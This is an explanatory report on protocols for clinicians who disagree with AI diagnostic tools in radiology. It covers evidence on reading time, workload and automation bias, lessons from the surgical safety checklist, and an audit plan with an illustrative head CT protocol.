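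That leaves the wording of the record largely to each hospital, and a careless rule can create legal risk. In many US courts, a patient's lawyer can offer a hospital's own policies as evidence of what its staff should have done. A protocol that demands a full written reason for every difference, and that the night shift routinely ignores, could hurt the hospital more in court than a shorter one that staff follow.

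## Effects on time, workload and decision stress

Clinicians on the night shift will skip a protocol that takes too long. Researchers have often timed clinicians working with AI, and found that the work gets faster in some settings and slower in others. They have measured stress much less often. None of the studies below measured whether a written protocol affects stress, so the evidence is indirect and comes from studies of the AI tools themselves.

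### How researchers measure stress

Decision stress is the strain of making or defending a decision. Researchers have no direct measure of it, so they use questionnaires that each cover a part:

| Questionnaire | What the clinician rates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) | Mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration during a task | Average of the six ratings, from 0 to 100 |
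| Decisional Conflict Scale | How uncertain, uninformed or unsupported they feel about one choice | 16 items, converted to a score from 0 to 100 |
| Measure of Moral Distress for Healthcare Professionals | How often they meet each of 27 situations, such as being unable to give the care they think is right, and how much it distresses them | Frequency times distress for each situation, added up, from 0 to 432 |
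| Maslach Burnout Inventory | How often they feel exhausted, detached from patients or effective at work | 22 items, with a separate score for each of the three feelings |

The questionnaires also cover different lengths of time. The NASA-TLX is about the task a person has just finished, while burnout builds up over months.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) used the plain average of the six NASA-TLX ratings, which some researchers weight. Only the frustration rating, which covers feeling insecure or discouraged, comes close to measuring the stress of a disputed decision. If a disagreement with the AI raised frustration by 30 points and left the other five ratings unchanged, the average would rise by only 5 points.

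Zhu and colleagues measured workload, which is unusual. The reading-time studies below recorded time in seconds, findings and sometimes confidence, so they can't show whether faster work felt easier. None of the AI studies in this section reports a score for decisional conflict or moral distress.

### Reading times in live care

The strongest evidence on time comes from a 2026 trial in Seoul, which randomised real patients. Hwang and colleagues studied 911 adults without symptoms who had a low-dose chest CT as part of a health check. Ten radiologists read 447 of the scans with AI software that finds and measures lung nodules, and 464 without it. According to AuntMinnie, reading took 187 seconds with AI and 172 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

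The AI had a clearer effect on follow-up work. Radiologists recommended a follow-up scan for 15.3% of people when they used AI and 7.4% when they did not. If all of those people returned and each scan took as long to read as the first, there would be about eight extra scans per 100 people. Reading them would take 25 minutes, the same amount of time that using AI added to the first 100 readings. After a median of about seven months, nobody in either group had been diagnosed with lung cancer, so it is too early to tell whether the extra scans were worthwhile.

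In the aneurysm study by Kim and colleagues, which used test cases, AI cut reading time by about a quarter. Hwang and colleagues suggest two reasons why AI did not save time in Seoul. The software did not integrate well with the hospital's image system, and radiologists may examine an AI output more closely when it will affect a patient's care.

Radiologists read chest X-rays much faster than CT scans, so there is less time to save. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* covers 18,680 chest X-rays that 11 radiologists read in daily practice over four months. The radiologists could see the AI output during two of those months. Average reading time was 13.3 seconds with AI and 14.8 without. The whole saving came from X-rays on which the AI found no abnormality, where the time fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. When the AI flagged an abnormality, reading took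 about 18.5 seconds whether or not the radiologists could see its output.

AI doesn't always save the most time where disease is rare, although this pattern suggests it should. In *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray*, median reading time rose from 14 to 19 seconds after health screening centres introduced AI. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have slowed the radiologists, though the increase remained after adjustment for reader and type of finding.

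Results for prostate cancer vary just as much. According to *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence*, reporting time fell from 170 to 66 seconds in one study, barely changed in another and rose from 4.03 to 4.66 minutes in a third. Such results are hard to compare without knowing when the AI output appeared. Ewals and colleagues found that papers on lung nodules gave hardly any information about how radiologists used the AI or why they used it that way.

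The largest time saving came from software that also drafts the report. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026), eight radiologists in Singapore reported 1,054 chest X-rays without AI. After a four-week break, they reported the same X-rays with software that sorted the queue and listed findings. They accepted or rejected each finding, and the software put the accepted ones into a report. The median time from opening an X-ray to finishing the report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. For X-rays that the AI classed as normal, it fell to 12 seconds.

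The AI session always came second and used X-rays that the same radiologists had already reported, so memory may account for some of the time saved. The two sessions also used different computer systems to record times. The researchers measured speed but not accuracy, so they can't show whether 12 seconds was long enough to check the image properly.

### Skill or less checking

In *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*, five radiologists read 756 stored chest X-rays in seven batches, each X-ray with a draft report from a generative AI model. Reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, and the share of drafts they approved without changes rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. The radiologists may have learned to use the AI well or stopped looking as carefully.

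The extra approvals can explain very little of the time saved. Only 5.6 more drafts in every 100 were approved unedited, so each would have had to save almost two minutes (6.5 / 0.056 = 116 seconds) to lower the average by 6.5 seconds, and the average reading initially took less than half a minute. The radiologists must have become faster at most drafts, including ones they would have approved or edited anyway. Either practice with the software or less time spent looking at each image could explain this.

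Planted errors could help to show whether the radiologists were becoming more skilled or checking less. If they were becoming more skilled, they would catch as many wrong drafts in the seventh batch as in the first, but if they were checking less, they would miss more. *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, in Radiology Business, quotes the researchers as writing that growing comfort with the drafts "did not necessarily impact the diagnostic accuracy" of the final reports. The researchers call for studies in live care of whether long exposure changes what radiologists will accept.

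*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a study of AI that detects blood clots in the lungs, uses software logs to compare how long radiologists took to finish a report when they moved the cursor over the AI's predictions and when they did not. A department could use similar logs to see whether its staff open the AI's markings less often as they get faster. A cursor can pass over a marking that nobody reads, so the logs would work best alongside a count of errors.

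A reader study at the Technical University of Munich shows that AI can make radiologists faster and more confident without making them more accurate. Five radiologists with one to six years' experience read chest X-rays from 1,200 patients, once unaided and once with each of four commercial AI products. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* reports that three read faster, by 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four became more confident. None of the products consistently improved accuracy. Some radiologists did worse on lung nodules and fluid around the lungs with certain products because they reported more false positives.

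Radiologists in Munich also asked for a senior colleague's opinion less often when using some of the products. That reduces the senior's workload, but it removes a check when the junior's confidence may have grown faster than their accuracy.

Reading can become faster without becoming less accurate. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes another study of AI drafts, in which reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. Sensitivity for widening of the mediastinum, the space between the lungs, rose from 84.3% to 90.8%. The corresponding author was employed by the model's developer.

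### Lower workload scores

Zhu and colleagues tested an AI tool on 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics, mostly doctors. Each assessed ten past patients, five with the tool and five without. The tool estimated kidney patients' risk of death within a year and pregnant women's risk of premature birth. It also charted how the risk had changed over time, listed the factors behind it and wrote a short recommendation. The clinicians' average workload score on the NASA-TLX was 47.5 without the tool and 41.6 with it (p = 0.023).

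The AI's advice may not have caused the drop. Without the tool, the clinicians worked from a static summary of the patient's record, with no interactive charts, so a good graph of the blood results might have produced much of the same relief.

Senior clinicians' average time per case rose from 114 seconds without the tool to 132 with it, while juniors' fell from 111 to 75. Only nine seniors and three juniors had usable screen recordings, so both changes could be due to chance. The recordings did clearly show that seniors inspected points on the risk chart more often than juniors, by a factor of about three and a half. Zhu and colleagues think the seniors were testing the AI's reasoning while the juniors relied on its summary.

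The workload score fell by about six points in both groups, so the seniors' extra checking does not seem to have made the work feel harder. But a lower score is not evidence of safer decisions, since a person who thinks less about a case reports less mental demand. With the tool, the juniors' accuracy fell from 73% to 60% and the seniors' rose from 56% to 80%. This analysis included only three juniors and five seniors, so neither change is strong evidence of an effect.

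The clinicians filled in the questionnaire after each block of five cases, so any strain from disagreeing with the AI would have been averaged with the strain from easier cases.

### The strain of disagreeing with an AI

*Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) examines disagreement more closely, reporting on Shared CAIRE, a UK project in which 21 clinicians held simulated consultations with actors. The clinicians had to decide whether to start a patient on insulin or, in other consultations, whether to recommend a caesarean. The AI was a mock-up, and the researchers made some of its recommendations conflict with clinical guidance.

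In interviews afterwards, several clinicians said that disagreeing with the AI was uncomfortable. One said that it "made me second guess myself quite a lot". Another still disagreed, but found it unpleasant and felt guilty for perhaps not knowing the subject well enough. All of them expected to be held liable if a patient came to harm. Others found the AI reassuring, including one who said it had covered points they had missed.

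The clinicians generally preferred a version that gave them relevant figures without recommending a treatment. Lawton and colleagues advise hospitals to use only such tools until product liability law changes. That might spare clinicians some discomfort, but the tools they find more comfortable do not always lead to better decisions. In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians who saw a single recommended treatment made better decisions than those who saw a list of treatments to avoid.

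Clinicians who worry about responsibility can also use up the time that AI is supposed to save. In one version, the AI had already discussed the options and agreed on a decision with the patient, and the clinician could approve it without a consultation. Every clinician who tried this version still chose to see the patient.

Shared CAIRE used interviews rather than a stress scale, so it can't show how strong these worries were or how long they would last in daily work.

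### Alerts and burnout

In *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, Modi (2026) argues that hospitals often add AI to existing work without removing other tasks. A doctor who already knows a patient is getting worse may still have to check the AI's risk score, acknowledge the alert and record whether they agree. Modi calls this "verification work". It can involve dozens of alerts in a shift, many of which require an entry whether or not they matter.

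Modi cites a study by McDonald and colleagues in which clinicians who received more alerts reported a higher workload and more emotional exhaustion, even when the alerts had become more accurate. Modi also cites research that found higher burnout scores after hospitals introduced AI tools for documentation and decision support. Clinicians spent less time on each note but felt more mentally tired from monitoring the software.

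These links do not prove that AI causes burnout. Wards with sicker patients probably produce more alerts and also exhaust their staff. A survey that found more burnout among radiologists who use AI would have a similar weakness, because overworked departments have more reason to buy AI. Stronger evidence would come from following the same staff before and after a hospital introduces AI, alongside a comparable group without it. Modi's article is an opinion piece about decision support in general, so its conclusions may not hold for radiologists reading images.

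### Falling use over a shift

Clinicians can often stop opening a tool they find burdensome. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week study published in *Nature Medicine*. The study covered 1,138 patients and tested SHAKED, a decision support system built on several language models, in one of two parallel units of an emergency department.

Experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour of a shift (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultation cycles were 9.4 minutes shorter with the system, but this difference could be due to chance.

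If doctors open the system for 60% of patients at the start of a shift, and the odds of opening it keep falling by 28% every hour, they will open it for about 29% of patients after four hours and 10% after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but the odds ratio doesn't show the cause. The department may have been busier later in the shift, or doctors may have taken over patients whose treatment a colleague had already planned. Fatigue is also a poor explanation for the drop from one week to the next. The novelty may have faded, or doctors may have decided the system wasn't much help. They used it selectively, and the odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

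*Emergency AI Faces Workflow Barriers* describes another emergency department tool, which gave early predictions about hospital admission. Doctors often still waited for test results or a specialist's agreement before acting, so the predictions had no effect on when patients left the department. After using the tool, staff became less positive about AI in some respects.

Doctors could likewise skip an optional check in a protocol more often as a shift goes on, when they are most likely to need it. Making the check compulsory would keep them doing it, but would add work when they are already tired.

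### A time budget

A department can estimate the cost of a protocol before introducing it. For a step that applies to every case, the time added each day is the number of cases multiplied by the seconds the step takes. For a step that applies only to disagreements, it is:

added time = cases per day × share of cases with a disagreement × seconds per disagreement

Radiologists at the Singapore hospital report on about 400 chest X-rays a day. In the study there, their reports differed from the AI's findings on 49% of X-rays, mostly because they had removed something the AI suggested. In the study of emergency head CTs from 18 hospitals, disagreements occurred on 3.3% of scans. The table is based on guesses that entering a first judgement takes 15 seconds and that a second look with a written reason takes 60, so a department should time its own staff.

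| | Head CT | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per day | 60 | 400 |
| Share with a disagreement | 3.3% | 49% |
| First judgement on every case | 15 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Second look and written reason, disagreements only | 2 minutes | 196 minutes |

For head CTs, using the protocol only when clinician and AI disagree avoids most of the added time. For chest X-rays, it would take almost twice as long as writing a short entry on every case. With these timings, the limited protocol takes less time than the short entries only if clinician and AI disagree on fewer than 25% of cases (15 / 60).

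A narrower trigger would reduce the time spent writing reasons. The Singapore radiologists and the AI agreed on 99.1% of X-rays about whether a lung had collapsed. If the protocol required a written reason only for disagreements about that finding, the department would have about four entries a day, taking four minutes in total.

AI may save less time than the protocol takes. The study of daily practice found a saving of 1.5 seconds per chest X-ray, which comes to 10 minutes over 400 X-rays, or a tenth of the time needed for the first judgements. A saving as large as Singapore's would easily exceed the time the protocol takes. But radiologists would probably lose much of that saving if they had to commit to a reading before they saw the AI's draft.

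In slower tasks, clinicians handle fewer cases, but a protocol can add more time to each. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, answering before seeing the AI's opinion added about a minute and a half per case, or 30 minutes over 20 cases. In the lung CT studies that Ewals and colleagues reviewed, using AI as a second reader lengthened reporting by 11% to 26%. The same increase would add 19 to 45 seconds to the 172 seconds that an unaided reading took in Seoul. A protocol can also reduce work, as the one in the MASAI trial did by cutting screen readings by 44%.

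Daily totals don't show when the delay happens. A delay of two minutes a day for head CTs is trivial unless both disagreements come up while a stroke patient is waiting for t-PA.

### Protection or paperwork

A protocol might relieve stress by making decisions easier to defend. Without one, a radiologist who disagrees with the AI during a night shift has to work out whom to call, what to write down and whether the hospital will support the decision. A protocol can settle all of this in advance. If the patient is harmed, the radiologist can show that they followed the agreed steps. The mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan twice, which gives some reason to think that this would help in court.

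Lawton and colleagues recommend that hospitals write guidance for cases where clinicians and AI disagree, and state in it that the hospital does not expect clinicians to defer to the AI. This addresses the fears that clinicians expressed in Shared CAIRE, but the project did not test whether such guidance eases them.

The opposite view is that a protocol adds stress through paperwork and surveillance. Modi describes hospitals that track how often clinicians override the AI, and clinicians who feel they must justify ignoring its advice more than following it. The records that protect radiologists in court also let managers count how often each radiologist disagrees with the AI. Some radiologists at the European congress session in March 2026 worried about this.

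The same protocol could leave radiologists more at ease with their decision on a disputed head CT and still exhaust them with hundreds of routine entries. Scores for decisional conflict would then fall after disputed cases, while burnout scores would rise over the following year. A trial that used only the NASA-TLX after a short session could miss both changes.

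## Introducing a protocol and keeping it in use

A hospital can write a good protocol and find a year later that staff fill in the form without doing the checks. This has happened with the surgical safety checklist, which thousands of hospitals have adopted since 2008. Researchers have measured patient outcomes and observed how staff used the checklist.

### The surgical checklist as a precedent

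The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, most of them routine steps such as confirming the patient's identity and counting sponges. The surgical team confirms the items aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. A diagnostic checklist, by contrast, prompts the clinician to question a conclusion.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made a similar comparison at 101 hospitals in the province, which required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist.

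| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Number before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 operations |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The odds ratio for death was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. This interval rules out anything close to the halving in the first study but is consistent with a modest benefit. If the fall of 0.06 percentage points was real, about 64 fewer patients died in the three months studied after the checklist came in.

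The Ontario study also had fewer deaths to prevent, because about 61% of its operations were day surgery, compared with roughly 10% in the first study. Day surgery can't be the whole explanation, because deaths among Ontario's inpatients fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which could also be due to chance.

The hospitals also introduced the checklist in different ways. Each of the eight hospitals had a local project leader, the support of its management and a full-time data collector. The researchers measured existing practice, told the local leaders where it fell short and let them fit the checklist to the hospital's routine. Each hospital started with one to four operating rooms. Even so, the share of patients who received all six safety measures the researchers tracked rose only from 34.2% to 56.7%. In Ontario, 37 of the 101 hospitals started in the same month. Nearly all of them ran an educational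 programme or made some other special effort, but the province did not require team training.

Urbach and colleagues offer several explanations for the weaker result. Ontario's staff may not have carried out the checklist properly, although hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Staff in the earlier studies knew researchers were watching, which tends to improve performance. Hospitals with good results are also more likely to publish them. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results.

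A more careful introduction might reproduce the early results if poor use was the problem, but training will not reproduce them if observation or selective publication inflated them.

### Boxes ticked without the check

There is good evidence that reported use can be wrong. In an editorial on the Ontario study, Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted the self-reported compliance, which The Hospitalist covered in *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. For *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* (2024), Facey, Baxter and colleagues later watched 51 operations at a large teaching hospital in Ontario. Nurses often ticked every box in advance, and one had finished the form while the team was still putting the patient to sleep. Teams rarely held the debriefing at the end of an operation, but the boxes for it were always ticked when nurses showed researchers the screen.

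The nurses did this for practical reasons. The hospital wanted every chart complete, and it could send a chart back weeks later with an empty box marked as a charting error, sometimes to a nurse who had not been in the room for that step. The form had a "no" option, but most nurses did not regard it as a real choice. Facey and colleagues studied one hospital about seven years after the Ontario roll-out, so they can't show that false ticks caused the earlier result.

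Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared records with video of 45 operations in Copenhagen. Staff had completed 89% of the checklist items according to the records, but only 47% according to the videos. The researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so staff may have checked others silently. But the staff had agreed to be filmed, which may have made them more careful than usual.

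Under SEP-1, a US quality measure for sepsis care, missing any one element can make a patient's whole care count as noncompliant, as Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*. Hospitals may then put effort into documentation and coding that could have gone into care. The measure also depends on when sepsis began, and in one study reviewers agreed on that time for only 36% of patients.

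Under an AI protocol, software can log when the radiologist opened the scan, saw the AI output and signed the report, so nobody has to tick a box for those steps. Only the radiologist knows whether they re-examined a flagged area, so the form needs a "not done" option that carries no penalty. The audit should report each step separately.

### Eight steps for introducing a protocol

Hospitals have little research to guide them. Wenderott and colleagues systematically reviewed studies of AI in routine medical imaging because there was little systematic evidence on what makes its introduction succeed. Most of the steps below are therefore based on expert advice.

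| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Choose the task and risk level | Expert advice |
| Observe current work | Expert advice. The eight-hospital study did this, but along with much else |
| Run the AI without showing its output | Expert advice, plus evidence that accuracy varies between sites |
| Draft the form with its users | Expert advice, plus observations of forms that led to false records |
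| Train with deliberately wrong AI cases | Inference from experiments that measured automation bias but did not test this training |
| Pilot | Expert advice. The eight-hospital study also started small |
| Measure | Expert advice, plus video evidence that records can mislead |
| Revise when the AI version changes | Expert advice, plus evidence that accuracy can change |

### Choosing the task and risk level

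*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, recommends matching human oversight to clinical risk. Administrative tasks might need only an audit afterwards, while diagnosis and treatment need checks beforehand and a clear way to escalate problems.

A hospital can't assume that a cleared product helps patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for studies of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

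Risk also depends on what the software can do without human approval. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy. The head CT examples here are illustrations.

| Level | Human authorisation | Head CT example |
|---|---|---|
| A0: informational support | The clinician decides and acts | The software displays last year's scan beside the new one |
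| A1: advisory decision support | The clinician decides and acts, with advice | It flags a possible bleed |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | The clinician must explicitly approve each action before it happens | It prepares an order for a repeat scan and waits |
| A3: bounded delegated action | Nobody approves the individual case at the time, but the software must stay within set limits | It moves flagged scans up the queue |
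| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Nobody approves each action, and the software can adapt what it does | It schedules follow-up scans and changes the plan as results arrive |

The largest change in human authorisation comes between A2 and A3. Up to A2, a protocol can list what the clinician should check before acting. From A3, no clinician is there to disagree, so safety depends on the limits, on monitoring and on someone being able to stop the software. Liu and Liu suggest that hospitals record what the software may do and under which conditions, along with the local evidence that justifies it. If those conditions are not met, the hospital should withhold the action, lower the level or suspend the software.

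The levels apply to a particular task and action, so one product can have several. By these definitions, the head CT software is at A1 when it flags a bleed and at A3 when it reorders the queue. Every scan that moves up pushes others back, including any with a bleed that the AI missed. A sensible limit would be a maximum wait for unflagged emergency scans.

The scheme is a proposal. Liu and Liu call for independent studies of whether people classify software consistently and whether the scheme affects care. They also point out that a hospital may reasonably stay at A1 or A2.

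### Before clinicians see the output

The first step should be to observe staff at work, because they may not work the way the hospital's documents describe. For head CTs, an observer could sit in on several night shifts, time how long the on-call neuroradiologist takes to answer, and note whether radiologists already know from the order of the queue that a scan has been flagged.

In the next step, a silent run, the AI analyses every new scan but the clinicians treating the patient don't see the result. The hospital compares the stored outputs with confirmed diagnoses. Suppose the hospital does 60 head CTs a day and 8.5% show a bleed, as in the audit by Pettet and colleagues. A four-week run would include about 143 bleeds. If the AI caught 86% of them, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 80% to 91%. That is precise enough to reveal a serious local problem but not a small one.

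During a silent run, when the AI's results are hidden from the radiologists reading the scans, another radiologist should check disagreements between the AI and the readings at least daily and contact the treating doctor about any missed bleed. At the rate in the study of emergency head CTs from 18 hospitals, a four-week run would include about ten patients with a bleed that only the AI had found.

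### The form, the training and the pilot

Clinicians should help write the form because they and the people who build AI want different information. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and what to do about it, while the experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures. A form written by the supplier could easily explain the software well but leave out whom to call.

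In *ESR Essentials* guidance on outlining organs and tumours on scans, Chupetlovska, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2025) recommend trying a draft protocol on a few test cases and refining it. They report that radiotherapy studies have found that a clear written protocol can reduce differences between readers' outlines, and that structured training and a visual atlas can bring the outlines closer to an expert's.

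Training clinicians on deliberately wrong AI outputs could plausibly help, though none of the experiments described earlier tested whether it reduces later errors. Qazi and colleagues found that doctors followed planted errors even after a 20-hour AI course, so explaining that AI makes mistakes is probably not enough. With practice cases, a radiologist who accepts a wrong answer finds out at once and can see what they overlooked.

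The practice set should include missed bleeds, false flags and plenty of correct outputs. A radiologist who sees the AI fail in half of the practice cases may learn to dismiss it. Measuring how often radiologists accept wrong advice and reject right advice, before and after training, would show whether the course had replaced one error with another.

*Study: Safety checklist reduces mortality*, a trade article, recommends piloting the surgical checklist in one operating room and testing it again there before extending it to others. It also advises hospitals to have clinicians lead the work and to find out early where staff are not using the checklist. A head CT pilot should include nights and weekends, when radiologists missed most of the bleeds in the 18-hospital study. The department should also decide beforehand what would end the pilot, such as two delayed stroke treatments in a month.

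### Who keeps watch after launch

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) reported on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies described a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch.

Yesil doesn't name the review, so readers can't easily check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as a formal mechanism. The article's claim that oversight "vanishes" is stronger than the finding, because a hospital may have an oversight committee that researchers studying its software never mention. Twelve studies is also a very small sample. Even if one deployment in five had such a mechanism, a random sample of 12 would include none about 7% of the time.

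Evans (2026) writes that the many guidelines for developing and evaluating clinical decision support have limitations in how they cover health professionals' involvement. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, describe the evidence on specific monitoring methods as sparse and varied. A hospital that wants to monitor its clinical AI therefore has no standard method to copy.

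Mingels and Penders report that clinicians in the Dutch interviews largely left trust and accountability to their institutions, yet described limited legal and organisational support for dealing with uncertainty or errors in AI. The study included only eight clinicians, so it can't show how common this is. It does suggest why a protocol should name a person to contact about a suspected AI error and describe what that person will do.

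Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases in which nobody is clearly responsible for monitoring and correcting clinical AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, another 2026 review, proposes that developers document the software's limitations and validate updates, that hospitals handle local evaluation, training, monitoring and incidents, and that clinicians interpret each output for their patient. The review argues that leaving everything to clinicians would be wrong because they can't inspect the training data or alter an update. These are expert opinions, but they give a hospital a list of jobs to assign to named people.

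### Four things to audit

An audit can start with four measures:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Completion | The share of eligible cases in which the clinician carried out a required step, with a separate figure for each step |
| Time to acceptance | The time between the AI output appearing and the clinician accepting it |
| Agreement rate | The share of cases in which the final decision matches the AI output, month by month |
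| Planted test cases | The share of deliberately wrong AI outputs, on stored cases with known answers, that clinicians reject |

Existing guidance supports some of these measures. Chupetlovska and colleagues recommend tracking how long radiologists spend adjusting the AI's outlines, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends monitoring override rates. Given the Copenhagen results, a department should also watch a few cases to check completion.

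Faster acceptance and rising agreement may together be a sign of automation bias, even though both can look like success. If the software, the patients and the radiologists' own skill stay the same, their independent readings should match the AI's about as often as before. A rise in final agreement then means that radiologists are deferring to the AI more often. If they are also deciding faster, they are probably checking less before they defer.

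An invented example shows how to tell. A department reads 1,800 head CTs a month and records each radiologist's first judgement.

| | Month 1 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement differs from the AI | 59 scans | 59 scans |
| Radiologist switches to the AI's answer | 14 scans | 41 scans |
| Final agreement, all scans | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| Median time to switch | 70 seconds | 25 seconds |

Overall agreement rises by only 1.5 percentage points, which few people would notice on a chart. But radiologists now switch to the AI's answer in 69% of disagreements, up from 24%. If most of the AI's flags on scans that radiologists call clear are false, as in the 18-hospital study, many of the additional switches are mistakes.

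The radiologists may also have learned which flags to trust, or an update may have made the AI more accurate. Planted cases help distinguish these explanations from reduced checking.

The wrong outputs must go only on stored scans, never on those of a patient waiting for care, and the software must keep the resulting reports out of real records. Staff should know that tests happen, but not when. A department would need about 82 planted cases in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rejection rate from 80% to 60%. With 60 head CTs a day, that is fewer than one scan in 100 over six months. Eighty-two cases are too few to judge individual radiologists, and using the results that way would probably make staff wary of the tests.

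### When the AI version changes

Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, advises ultrasound departments to recheck automated measurements when the software version changes. Manufacturers can update an algorithm under a plan set in advance, and its performance may change. *Application of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and treatment of thyroid cancer* recommends revalidation after any material update.

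The department can keep a set of local scans with confirmed diagnoses and run the old and new versions of the AI on it. It should review each scan where the results differ, as well as the totals. Suppose the set has 100 bleeds, and the new version finds four that the old one missed but misses two that the old one found. Sensitivity has risen by two percentage points. But if both new misses are thin bleeds next to the skull, radiologists who have learned to rely on the AI for such bleeds need to know before their next shift.

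The update may also make the form out of date. A check for calcification is less useful if the new version rarely mistakes calcification for blood and now makes other errors instead. After a major update, the department should repeat a short silent run, revise the checks and start collecting its agreement and timing figures afresh. It can plan for this only if the supplier announces updates beforehand, so the purchase contract should require this notice.

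### A sample protocol for the head CT case

This one-page protocol is an illustration and not for clinical use. It assumes the software marks suspicious areas and can hide its output until the radiologist has saved an answer.

| Head CT for suspected stroke | Instructions to the radiologist |
|---|---|
| Scope | Use this for adults with a suspected stroke. It covers AI version 3.2 at the standard threshold. If the screen shows another version, read without the AI. |
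| Own judgement | Read the whole scan with the AI output hidden. Enter "bleed" or "no bleed" and how sure you are. |
| Display | The output appears when you save. If it is missing, select "AI unavailable" and carry on. Do not wait for it. |
| Checks | Look at every marked area. Consider motion blur, calcification and tumour, and compare any earlier scan. An unmarked scan can still contain a bleed. |
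| Disagreement | If your first answer differs from the AI's, tell the stroke team that the scan is in dispute and call the on-call neuroradiologist, whose answer is final. If you have no answer after five minutes, decide with the stroke doctor. |
| Record | The software saves both answers, the version and the times. Write a reason if the final decision differs from your first answer or from the AI's. "AI flagged it" is not a reason. |
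| Audit | The named lead reviews every disagreement and 20 randomly chosen agreed scans each week, runs the planted tests, and can switch the AI off. Report suspected AI errors to the lead. |

The required first answer is the most debatable part of the protocol because the evidence for it is mixed, but here it takes a few seconds and provides the baseline for the audit. A hospital that finds it too slow could require it only on a sample of scans.

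Suppose the 50-year-old from the head CT case arrives with slurred speech and a weak right arm. The radiologist opens the scan at 02:10, sees no blood and saves "no bleed, fairly sure" at 02:14. The AI output then appears with a mark on the left side of the brain. The radiologist looks again and finds a faint bright line there. The image isn't blurred and nothing suggests a tumour, but the line could be calcification, and there is no earlier scan to compare it with.

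At 02:15 the radiologist tells the stroke team that the scan is in dispute, and the team holds the t-PA. The neuroradiologist answers the call, opens the scan at 02:18 and sees that the line follows the folds of the brain's surface across three slices, as blood would. At 02:20 the radiologist changes the answer to "bleed" and records the neuroradiologist's finding as the reason. The stroke team does not give t-PA. Later that week, the lead confirms the bleed on a follow-up scan and counts the case as a correct switch to the AI's answer.

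The dispute took six minutes. Most patients in this position would probably have no bleed, and those who needed t-PA would get it six minutes late. The pilot should therefore record every delay as well as every bleed caught.

If the AI had missed this bleed too, the patient would probably have received t-PA, and the weekly review would have been unlikely to catch the error. If two in every 1,000 agreed scans contained a missed bleed, a weekly sample of 20 would include one about every six months. The lead could find more by also reviewing the first scan of any patient who is found to have a bleed within the next few days.
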